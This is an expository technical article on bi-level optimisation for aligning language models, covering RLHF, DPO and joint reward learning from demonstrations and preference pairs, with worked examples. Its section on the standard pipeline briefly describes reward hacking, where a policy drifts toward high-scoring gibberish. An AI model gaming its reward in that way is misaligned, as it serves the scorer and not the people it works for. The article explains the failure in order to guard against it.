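# Bi-level optimisation for aligning language models with scarce preference data, and its convergence guarantees

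## Preference data, reward models and problems with two levels

Bi-level optimisation deals with nested problems, in which the objective of one problem depends on the solution of another. Researchers use it to align language models, that is, to train them to respond the way people want. The inner problem trains a model. The outer problem sets something that the training depends on, such as a reward or the weights on the training data, and researchers score each setting by how well the trained model fits human data they trust. They usually add the outer problem because good human preference data are expensive and therefore scarce. It is harder to tell whether the nesting itself helps or whether the gains come from the additional data that nested methods tend to use.

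### From demonstrations to a reward

A pretrained language model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant by training it further on human data. Most current methods derive from the one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models.

The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and a response for the model to imitate. It then trained GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. The model defines a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, which is a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstrated responses more probable by maximising the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the demonstrations.

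Judging two answers is much easier than writing a good one, as Lambert (2025) points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The next step therefore collects preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses and a label for the response that a person prefers. For InstructGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt supplied 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. A raw count of pairs thus overstates how much human judgement a dataset holds.

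Turning pairs into a training signal takes some account of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a reward $r(x,y)$ and sets the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

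If two responses have equal rewards, the model predicts that each is chosen half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the response with the higher reward is chosen 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt does not change them. One therefore cannot tell from pairs alone whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt.

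A reward model is a neural network that outputs $r(x,y)$. Developers fit it by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. InstructGPT's 31,000 prompts for this stage carried no human labels, so any mistake in the reward model went straight into training. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the familiar failure, reward hacking, in which the policy drifts towards high-scoring text that is in fact gibberish. Developers guard against it with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step:

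$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another, and $\beta > 0$ sets the price of distance.

The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. By 2026 it is only one part of the training that follows pretraining. According to Lambert, preference tuning now mostly shapes style and other subtle qualities, while reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers improves performance in fields such as mathematics. Demand for preference pairs has still grown. For example, Tülu 3, a fully open recipe, uses about a million of them.

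### A closed form for the tuned policy

If the policy may be any distribution at all, the penalised objective has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) set out the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The optimal policy is the reference policy times the exponentiated reward, normalised:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

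To see why, take the quantity inside the objective for one prompt, $r - \beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and rewrite it as $\beta\,[\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}) - \log \pi]$. The definition of $\pi^*$ turns the first logarithm into $\log \pi^* + \log Z(x)$. Averaged over responses drawn from $\pi$, the objective becomes

$$-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

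Suppose the reference policy splits evenly between two responses with rewards 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives the better response probability 0.73. A smaller penalty, $\beta = 0.5$, raises that to 0.88, and a larger one, $\beta = 10$, lowers it to about 0.52.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets round this by running the formula backwards. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$, and because $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses in a pair, it cancels from the gap that the Bradley–Terry model needs. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

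$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Each gradient step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, giving little weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin. On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, with models of up to six billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO matched or beat the reinforcement learning algorithm used for InstructGPT. The closed form is also useful for nested methods, because it gives the policy that ideal training on a given reward would produce, without having to run that training.

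### What "limited" preference data can mean

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024) motivate the bi-level method in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* with the case where high-quality preference data are very limited. The reward model then reflects human preferences poorly, and reinforcement learning optimises the wrong objective. But preference data can be limited in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

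Preference data can be scarce simply because there are too few pairs. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large-scale collection is expensive and slow. Lambert puts the cost of a human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for a label from an AI model. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 1% of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and it consistently outperformed strong baselines trained on 10%. Their method also learns from a large pool of unpaired responses, which it sorts into likely winners and losers by a threshold on the reward, so the 1% covers only the labelled pairs.

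Labels can also be wrong. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of that disagreement is honest difference of taste, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a probability between 0 and 1. Mistaken labels do a different kind of damage. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) work it out in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*. Let $\eta$ be the true probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$, let $\varepsilon_0$ be the chance that a label flips when $a$ is the true preference, and $\varepsilon_1$ the chance that it flips when $b$ is. The labels then favour $a$ with probability

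$$q = (1-\varepsilon_0)\,\eta + \varepsilon_1 (1-\eta).$$

With clean labels, DPO converges to a reward gap of $\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$, where $\eta$ is the share of people who prefer response $a$. Label noise changes this to $\log(q/(1-q))$, where $q$ is the share of recorded labels that favour $a$. If $\eta$ is 0.9 and a fifth of all labels flip at random, $q$ is 0.74 and the learned gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Even with unlimited data of the same quality, the gap would still be 1.05.

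Preference data can also have poor coverage, with accurate and plentiful labels for the wrong prompts or the wrong responses. More than 96% of InstructGPT's data was in English, and nearly half of the prompts for its reward model were requests for open-ended generation. Lambert reports that pairs work best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, though he adds that the evidence for this is not well documented. If he is right, a preference set becomes less useful as training changes the model.

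Weak models can supply either the labels or the responses in preference data. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a small, cheap model labels the pairs and a stronger model learns from them. The work builds on Tao and Li's finding that such labels sometimes match or surpass human supervision. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), Geng, Ivison and colleagues built pairs using only the UltraFeedback responses written by models weaker than the one they meant to improve, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with an average score of 63.9 on eight benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses lowered the score to 56.1, presumably because the model learned to imitate worse responses. DPO on the same pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

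The gain is small, but a cleaner experiment shows the mechanism. Geng and colleagues started with a model that averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings cut the average to 4.4, while training with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1. Fine-tuning moves a model towards the example answers, whereas DPO moves it in the direction of the preferred answer and may take it far past that answer. Two poor responses can therefore make a useful preference pair, and whether "weak" data count as low-quality depends on the training loss.

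*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) proves that training only on preferences can produce a significantly suboptimal model, even with unlimited noiseless data and computing power and fresh comparisons throughout training. A noiseless comparison shows which answer is better but not by how much. The result is relevant to every method that uses only preference pairs, whether or not it is bi-level.

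### Problems with two levels

The general form of a bi-level problem, as Jiang, He and colleagues (2026) write it in *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization*, is

$$\min_x f(x, y^*(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y g(x,y).$$

The upper level chooses $x$ and the lower level chooses $y$. For each candidate $x$, one solves the lower-level problem to get $y^*(x)$, then evaluates the upper-level objective $f$ at that solution. This gives a function of $x$ alone, the hyper-objective $F(x) = f(x, y^*(x))$. Besides alignment, Jiang and colleagues list tuning hyperparameters (settings that ordinary training leaves fixed) and machine unlearning among the uses of such problems.

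An example with one number makes the mechanics visible. Let $y$ be a single number that we fit to two sources of data, one with mean 1 and the other with mean 5. The first source has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, so the lower-level problem is

$$\min_y \; w\,(y-1)^2 + (1-w)(y-5)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w(y-1) + (1-w)(y-5) = 0$, so $y^* = 5 - 4w$. Suppose a trusted set, a small collection of high-quality examples used to judge the result, has mean 2. The upper-level objective is then $(y-2)^2$, and substituting $y^*$ gives the hyper-objective $(3-4w)^2$.

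| Weight $w$ on the source with mean 1 | Fitted value $y^*$ | Upper-level loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best weight is 0.75. The weight $w$ does not appear in the upper-level loss $(y-2)^2$ and affects it only by changing the fitted value $y^*$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$, called the hypergradient, therefore depends on how $y^*$ changes with $w$. Here the hypergradient follows directly from the formula $y^*=5-4w$. For a language model no such formula exists, and each evaluation of $y^*$ requires a training run.

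Reweighting is unnecessary in this one-number example, because anyone who knows the trusted mean could set $y = 2$ directly. But a language model has billions of parameters, and a few hundred trusted examples may be far too few to train it but enough to choose one or two weights. Reweighting is also limited, because weights between 0 and 1 can only produce a $y^*$ between 1 and 5. If the trusted mean were 6, no choice of $w$ would reach it.

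### What sits above and what sits below

Alignment research mainly sets up the two levels in one of two ways. In the first, the lower level trains the policy to maximise the current reward, and the upper level adjusts the reward based on how the trained policy behaves. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* describes this structure for a version of RLHF, and Li and colleagues use it to learn a single reward from demonstrations and preference pairs together.

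Ordinary RLHF also has a reward problem and a policy problem, but the reward model's loss depends only on the preference pairs, not on the policy. One can therefore fit the reward once, freeze it and then train the policy. Li and colleagues show that when they drop demonstrations from their upper-level objective, the two levels separate and their method reduces to this standard pipeline. The nesting matters only if the upper-level score changes when the lower-level solution does.

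The other arrangement puts data weights at the upper level and the model at the lower level, as in the example with two means. *ScaleBiO* (2024) generalises it to $m$ sources, such as public instruction datasets. The upper level sets the share of training examples drawn from each source, and the lower level trains a language model on the mixture. The model is evaluated by its loss on a validation set. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) weights groups of responses for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Its validation set contains only responses that labellers chose over an alternative, so a sound method ought to shift weight towards the group of chosen responses in the training data. The right direction is therefore known in advance, as 0.75 is in the example. Qu and colleagues weight individual preference pairs, with a weighted DPO loss at the lower level.

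The two arrangements differ greatly in the size of the upper-level variable. A mixture of sources has one weight per source, perhaps a few dozen in total. In some of Li and colleagues' experiments, the upper level is a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the lower-level policies have between 160 million and 2.8 billion.

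## Learning one reward from demonstrations and preferences together

The standard pipeline does not use demonstrations to train the reward model. Yet a demonstration is also evidence of what people value, since its writer chose that answer over others they could have written. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment*, therefore fit the reward to both demonstrations and preference pairs. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), is the bi-level method introduced above under the paper's earlier title.

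### Three losses

AIHF puts the parameters $\theta$ of a reward model $r(x,y;\theta)$ at the upper level and the policy at the lower level:

$$\min_\theta \; w_1 L_1(\theta) + L_2(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi^*_\theta = \arg\min_\pi L_3(\pi;\theta).$$

The lower-level loss $L_3$ is the penalised reinforcement learning objective from the standard pipeline with its sign reversed, so it equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy, minus the expected reward.

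At the upper level, $L_2$ is the usual Bradley–Terry loss on the preference pairs, and $L_1$ measures how well the resulting policy explains the demonstrations $D$:

$$L_1(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi^*_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The weight $w_1 \ge 0$ sets how much the demonstrations count relative to the pairs.

$L_1$ has the same form as the supervised fine-tuning loss, but Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that the policy must also be optimal for some reward. This constraint would rule out almost nothing if the reward model could assign any number to any response. Setting $r = \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ would then make almost any policy $\pi$ optimal, and minimising $L_1$ alone would give the same answer as supervised fine-tuning. In practice the reward model is a neural network, so what it learns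 from demonstrations on some prompts affects its scores on others. Any benefit of $L_1$ over fine-tuning has to come from this generalisation, or from the way the policy trains on the learned reward.

Theoretical support for such a benefit is mixed. In their tutorial, Zeng and colleagues argue for learning the reward behind the demonstrations, known as inverse reinforcement learning, because direct imitation can accumulate errors. One wrong token takes the model into text that the demonstrations do not cover, and older bounds on the resulting loss grow with the square of the sequence length. But they also cite a recent result that exact minimisation of the fine-tuning loss does not deteriorate on long sequences. Nobody minimises the loss of a large neural network exactly, so this result does not settle the matter.

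### The gradient of the demonstration term

To train the reward model, one needs the gradient of $L_1$ with respect to $\theta$. The parameters affect $L_1$ only through the trained policy, so this is a hypergradient, and in general such gradients are expensive. Here the closed form for the optimal policy makes it cheap. Taking logarithms of that formula gives

$$\log \pi^*_\theta(y\mid x) = \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x,y;\theta) - \log Z_\theta(x).$$

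The reference policy does not depend on $\theta$, so its term drops out when one differentiates. The reward term contributes $\tfrac1\beta\nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta)$. The normalising constant is a sum over all responses, and its logarithm has the derivative

$$\nabla_\theta \log Z_\theta(x) = \sum_{y'} \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y';\theta)/\beta}}{Z_\theta(x)}\cdot\frac{1}{\beta}\nabla_\theta r(x,y';\theta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi^*_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y';\theta)\big].$$

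The fraction inside the sum is the optimal policy itself, which is why the intractable sum turns into an average over samples. Putting the pieces together and restoring the minus sign gives

$$\nabla L_1(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y;\theta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y'\sim\pi^*_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta r(x,y';\theta)\big]\Big).$$

The bracketed term is the mean reward gradient on the demonstrations minus the mean reward gradient on the policy's samples. Gradient descent therefore raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the samples. When the two distributions match, the two means cancel and the reward stops changing.

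A general hypergradient contains the inverse of the lower-level Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which determines how far the lower-level solution moves when the upper level changes. In AIHF the Hessian cancels out. The reward enters $L_3$ linearly, so all the curvature comes from the KL term, which contributes $\beta/\pi(y\mid x)$ for each response. The inverse of this is $\pi(y\mid x)/\beta$, and the derivative of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ in $L_1$ is $1/\pi(y\mid x)$, so their product is $1/\beta$. Computing the hypergradient therefore requires samples from the policy but no derivatives of it. The cancellation relies on the policy being the exact optimum over all possible distributions, which a trained network only approximates.

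Li and colleagues include the factor $1/\beta$ in their proof of this gradient but omit it from the lemma. The omission would only rescale the step size if demonstrations were the only data, but with preference pairs in the objective it also changes the balance between the two datasets. Someone who follows the lemma with weight $w_1$ in effect minimises $\beta w_1 L_1 + L_2$, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the demonstrations get a tenth of the weight the stated objective gives them.

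### A case with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, and the reward model has a separate free parameter for each. Half of the demonstrations are A and half are B. The reference policy produces each response half the time and $\beta = 1$, but the current reward favours A by $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, so the optimal policy for that reward produces A 80% of the time.

The derivative of $L_1$ with respect to the reward of A is $-(0.5-0.8) = 0.3$, and for B it is $-(0.5-0.2) = -0.3$. A gradient step of size 1 lowers A's reward by 0.3 and raises B's by the same amount. The gap between the rewards shrinks to 0.79, the optimal policy's probability of A falls to 69%, and $L_1$ falls from 0.92 to 0.77. A second step lowers the probability of A to 60%. The updates shrink as the policy approaches an even split.

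We now add preference pairs in which people choose A over B 70% of the time. If $g$ is the reward gap between A and B, the derivative of $L_1$ with respect to $g$ is $\sigma(g) - 0.5$ and that of $L_2$ is $\sigma(g) - 0.7$. When $w_1 = 1$, the sum is zero at $\sigma(g) = 0.6$, so the policy chooses A 60% of the time. Raising $w_1$ to 4 lowers this to 54%. In this small case, the reward is a compromise between the two datasets, and the weight determines how close it is to each.

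The two losses can disagree even when people are perfectly consistent. Zeng and colleagues' tutorial derives a pairwise choice rule from the optimal policy, in which the reference policy multiplies each response's exponentiated reward. That rule matches the Bradley–Terry model used in $L_2$ only if the reference policy is uniform and $\beta = 1$. For example, the reference policy might favour A by 80 to 20, while people split evenly both when they write answers and when they compare them. Training on the pairs alone would then make the two rewards equal, while training on the demonstrations alone would make B's reward higher by 1.39 to offset the reference policy. With $w_1 = 1$ the fit ends halfway, and the policy writes A 67% of the time. That is closer to the people's even split than the 80% that would result from the pairs alone, but part of the reward now corrects for the reference policy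 instead of measuring how good a response is.

### What the algorithm does

Li and colleagues solve the problem by alternating between the levels. Their Algorithm 1 starts from an initial reward model and an initial policy, then repeats the following steps.

1. Hold the reward fixed and improve the policy on $L_3$ with a reinforcement learning method such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm that InstructGPT used.
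2. Draw a batch of demonstrations, and sample responses from the current policy.
3. Draw a batch of preference pairs.
4. Estimate the upper-level gradient. The demonstration part is $w_1$ times the difference between the mean reward gradient on the policy's samples and that on the demonstrations. The preference part is the ordinary reward-model gradient.
5. Move the reward parameters one step against this estimate and return to the first step.

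The exact gradient requires samples from $\pi^*_\theta$, the policy that full training on the current reward would produce. The algorithm instead samples from the current, partly trained policy, and the effect of this depends on how far that policy lags behind $\pi^*_\theta$. In the two-response example, 70% of the demonstrations are A. If the optimal policy for the current reward writes A 80% of the time, the correct update lowers A's reward. If training has so far brought the policy only to 65%, the estimated gradient has the opposite sign and the update raises A's reward. A reward that changes slowly gives the policy time to catch up, and Li and colleagues prove a finite-time guarantee for the alternating scheme.

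A related design fits the reward model more thoroughly in each round. Zeng and colleagues explain in their tutorial that this is difficult because, with the policy held fixed, the objective, which is the difference in mean rewards, can be increased without limit by raising the reward of the demonstrations and lowering that of the samples. The usual remedy is to treat each demonstration as the winner and the model's own response as the loser, and to minimise the bounded Bradley–Terry loss on these synthetic pairs.

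This remedy changes the problem slightly. In the example where the reference policy and the demonstrations are split evenly between A and B and the current policy chooses A 80% of the time, the synthetic pairs that contain both responses rank B above A four times out of five. Fitting the reward fully to these pairs would move the policy to 20% A, and the next round would move it back to 80%. Small reward steps avoid this oscillation, but they do not always lead to the maximum-likelihood answer. If 80% of the demonstrations were A, the policy would settle at 67% A instead of 80%, because the loss gives less weight to pairs that the reward already orders correctly. These results are exact for two responses with one free reward each, but a neural reward model that stops training early may behave differently.

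Unlike the standard pipeline, AIHF returns to the policy after each change in the reward, and the reward model, the policy and the reference must all stay available throughout. Li and colleagues acknowledge "potentially significant additional computational effort" but do not quantify it. If every round trained the policy to convergence, $K$ rounds would require about $K$ times as much reinforcement learning, plus the reward updates. Training the policy only partially in each round reduces this computation but worsens the lag described above. Hardware limits led Li and colleagues to replace PPO with online DPO for their seven-billion-parameter models. In online DPO, the reward model ranks fresh responses from the policy, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. This removes the need for PPO's critic, a further network that estimates expected reward at each token.

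### Learning the reward from demonstrations alone

Dropping $L_2$ leaves a bi-level problem that needs no preference pairs. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (2024) set up such a problem, and *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested one on language models using the synthetic-pair method.

Their first experiment fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, using 10,000 summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter model as demonstrations. After supervised fine-tuning, a GPT-4 model judged the small model's summaries better than the large model's 24% of the time. Repeated rounds of reward and policy training raised this to 33%. The small model was not trained directly on preference labels, but the large model had itself gone through RLHF on human preference data. The small model therefore learned from those preferences indirectly,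 so the experiment cannot show how well the method works without preference data.

The second experiment used a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraChat, a dialogue dataset that contains only demonstrations. The fine-tuned starting model scored 5.37 on MT-Bench, where a model judge scores answers to conversational questions out of ten. Two rounds of training raised its score to 6.33 and then 6.60. SPIN, which also pairs demonstrations with the model's own responses but trains the policy on them directly, without a separate reward model, reached 6.16 in its first round and fell to 3.29 in its second. Both methods learned from the same demonstrations, so additional data cannot explain the difference. But the first-round gap is small, and the larger second-round gap comes from a single failed run of SPIN.

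RewardBench tests the learned reward by itself, checking whether it ranks the better of two answers higher. Average accuracy rose from 55.9% for the starting model to 69.8% after two rounds, but accuracy on the safety questions fell from 62.2% to 48.9%, about what guessing would give. Demonstrations of helpful conversation may contain few good refusals for the reward to learn from.

Zeng and colleagues also bound the error that comes from having only finitely many demonstrations. If rewards lie between 0 and $C_r$ and the reference model's log-probabilities never fall below $C_p$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average log-likelihood measured on $|D|$ demonstrations lies within

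$$(C_r - C_p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2|D|}}$$

of its true value. With $C_r = 10$, $C_p = -100$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 10,000 demonstrations, the margin is about 1.5, and halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. A bound of this form, with no term for the size of the reward model, covers a reward chosen in advance. A reward fitted to the same demonstrations can overfit them by more.

### The same nesting outside language models

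Benechehab, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Rewards*, ask whether any dataset can supply its own reward. Their upper level maximises the likelihood of the observed data, as $L_1$ does. Their lower level trains a model by policy gradient, the basic method of reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward. The reward compares each generated output $\hat y$ with the observed output $y$:

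$$r_U(\hat y, y) = -(\hat y-y)^\top U\,(\hat y-y).$$

The matrix $U$ is the upper-level variable. The lower level replaces the KL penalty with a bonus of $\lambda$ times the entropy, which measures how spread out the model's outputs are. Unlike the AIHF reward, this reward requires the observed answer, so it cannot score responses to a new prompt.

If the data are Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and the model is Gaussian too, the problem has an exact solution, $U^* = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Sigma^{-1}$. In one dimension, training on the reward $-u(\hat y - y)^2$ gives a model with the correct mean for any $u$ and a variance of $\lambda/(2u)$, so the upper level only has to choose $u$ to match the variance of the data. If the data have variance 4 and $\lambda = 1$, the best value is $u = 1/8$, while $u = 1$ would give a variance of 0.5, eight times too small. Noisier data therefore need a weaker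 penalty on deviations. In this Gaussian case, ordinary maximum likelihood would find the same solution directly.

When there is no formula, Benechehab and colleagues compute the hypergradient by solving a linear system that involves the lower-level Hessian, a step that AIHF avoids. On synthetic data, their solver tuned a single number in 100 upper-level steps, each with 50 lower-level steps, and the result was close to the theoretical value.

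They then predicted the next state of a simulated running robot from its current state and action. The table shows the results on data collected by a medium-skill policy. Lower is better in both columns.

| Training loss | Squared error | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 4.59 | 0.73 |
| Policy gradient, $U$ fixed at the identity | 2.41 | 7.96 |
| Policy gradient, $U$ estimated from the data's covariance | 2.74 | 2.86 |
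| Policy gradient, $U$ from the bi-level solver | 2.31 | 2.32 |

The bi-level solver halves the squared error of maximum likelihood, but a fixed distance reward with no upper level has nearly as low an error. The upper level mainly gives a better likelihood than the fixed reward, though that of direct maximum likelihood is still far better.

Benechehab and colleagues obtained their classification results without a bi-level solver, using the formula for $U^*$ with a covariance estimated from the labels. Accuracy rose from 79.8% under maximum likelihood to 82.0% on a credit-default dataset, and from 48.6% to 52.4% on a dataset of poker hands. They did not test language models, but list fine-tuning them as future work.

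## Why pooling helps when preference pairs are few

The argument for AIHF depends on pooling, which means estimating a single reward from demonstrations and preference pairs together. Li and colleagues argue that pooling helps most when one dataset is much smaller than the other. They show this in the case of one prompt with a finite set of possible responses, where every estimate has an explicit formula.

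### Adding rewards and pooling counts

Suppose the prompt has $N$ possible responses and each has its own reward $R_i$. With a uniform reference policy, the closed form for the optimal policy becomes

$$\pi_i(R) = \frac{e^{R_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j} e^{R_j/\beta}}.$$

Fine-tuning on a set $D$ of demonstrations produces a policy that gives each response $i$ probability $d_i/|D|$, where $d_i$ is the number of demonstrations of that response. This policy is also optimal for the reward $R^D_i = \beta\log(d_i/|D|)$, so fine-tuning implicitly learns a reward.

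The standard pipeline then fits a separate reward $R^P$ to the pairs alone. Reinforcement learning multiplies the fine-tuned policy by the exponentiated reward, which adds the two exponents:

$$\pi^{\text{pipeline}}_i \propto e^{(R^D_i + R^P_i)/\beta}.$$

In this sum, a reward estimated from ten preference pairs counts as much as one estimated from ten thousand.

The joint method chooses a single $R$ to maximise the likelihood of all the data. If $p_{ij}$ is the number of pairs in which people preferred response $i$ to response $j$, it maximises

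$$\sum_i d_i \log \pi_i + \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $R_i$ to zero gives

$$d_i + \sum_{j\neq i} p_{ij} \;=\; |D|\,\pi_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (p_{ij}+p_{ji})\,\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

The left side is the number of times people chose response $i$, whether by writing it or by preferring it to another. The right side is the number that the policy predicts. With only two responses, $\pi_1+\pi_2=1$ and the solution is a simple share,

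$$\pi_1 = \frac{d_1+p_{12}}{|D|+|P|},$$

where $|P|$ is the number of pairs. Each demonstration and each pair counts as one observation.

For larger sets of responses, Li and colleagues write the pooled policy as a weighted average of the demonstration-only and preference-only policies, but this is exact only for two responses. With three or more, the predicted number of wins depends on the pooled policy, which generally differs from the preference-only policy.

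### Ten pairs and a hundred demonstrations

In the paper's numerical example, people like two responses, A and B, equally well, and $\beta = 1$. There are 100 demonstrations, split evenly between A and B, and 10 preference pairs, split 6 to 4 in favour of A. The fine-tuned policy writes A half the time, and the pairs imply a reward gap of $\log 1.5$, so the pipeline's policy writes A with probability $1.5/2.5 = 0.60$. Pooling the data gives $56/110$, or 0.51. Li and colleagues then reverse the sizes, with 10 demonstrations and 100 pairs. The table shows the probability of A under each method. The last row is an addition to their example, in which both datasets are unlimited and favour A 60% of the time.

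| Data | Demonstrations alone | Pairs alone | Pipeline | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 demonstrations (50 of A), 10 pairs (6 for A) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10 demonstrations (6 of A), 100 pairs (50 for A) | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Unlimited data, 60% for A in both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.60 |

In the last row the pipeline counts the same preference twice, which gives $0.6^2/(0.6^2+0.4^2) = 0.69$. More data cannot remove this error.

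Li and colleagues prove that pooling lowers the variance but do not work out by how much in the example. When the true share is one half, an estimate from $n$ observations has a standard error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.16 for the 10 pairs, 0.050 for the 100 demonstrations and 0.048 for all 110 observations. The pipeline adds log-odds, so their errors add too, and its standard error is about 0.17, slightly worse than that of the pairs alone. Pooling removes most of this error by keeping the ten pairs from degrading the estimate from the demonstrations, but the pairs add so little information that the pooled estimate is barely more precise than the demonstrations alone.

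How much the pipeline's error matters depends on what the policy is for. People like A and B equally in this example, so a policy that writes A 60% of the time pleases them as much as an even split. It counts as worse in this argument because the target is the frequencies of human choices. Zeng and colleagues, however, credit reinforcement learning with finding better responses than those in the demonstrations. If people do prefer A, a policy that writes it 69% of the time may serve them better than one that copies the 60%.

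A noisy reward does more harm when it ranks the responses wrongly. Suppose people prefer response A to response B 60% of the time. With ten preference pairs, there is a 17% chance that at least six favour B, in which case reinforcement learning will push the policy towards the worse response. If we add 100 demonstrations that each favour A with the same 60% probability, the chance that most of the 110 observations favour B falls to about 1%. This calculation, also not in the paper, is a better argument for pooling than the example with two equally good responses.

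### Responses that nobody demonstrated

Pooling can also fill gaps in the demonstrations. In the finite setting, fine-tuning gives zero probability to any response that no demonstration contains. Reinforcement learning multiplies that probability by an exponentiated reward, so it stays zero however much people like the response.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with 50 responses whose true rewards follow a very wide bell curve. The rewards all lie between 0.193 and 0.200, so with $\beta=1$ the ideal policy is almost uniform and gives each response a probability of about 2%. They draw 2,000 demonstrations, all from the first 45 responses, and 200 comparisons for each pair of responses. Over 100 repetitions, fine-tuning and the pipeline both give no probability to the last five responses and too much to the others, whereas the pooled policy avoids this.

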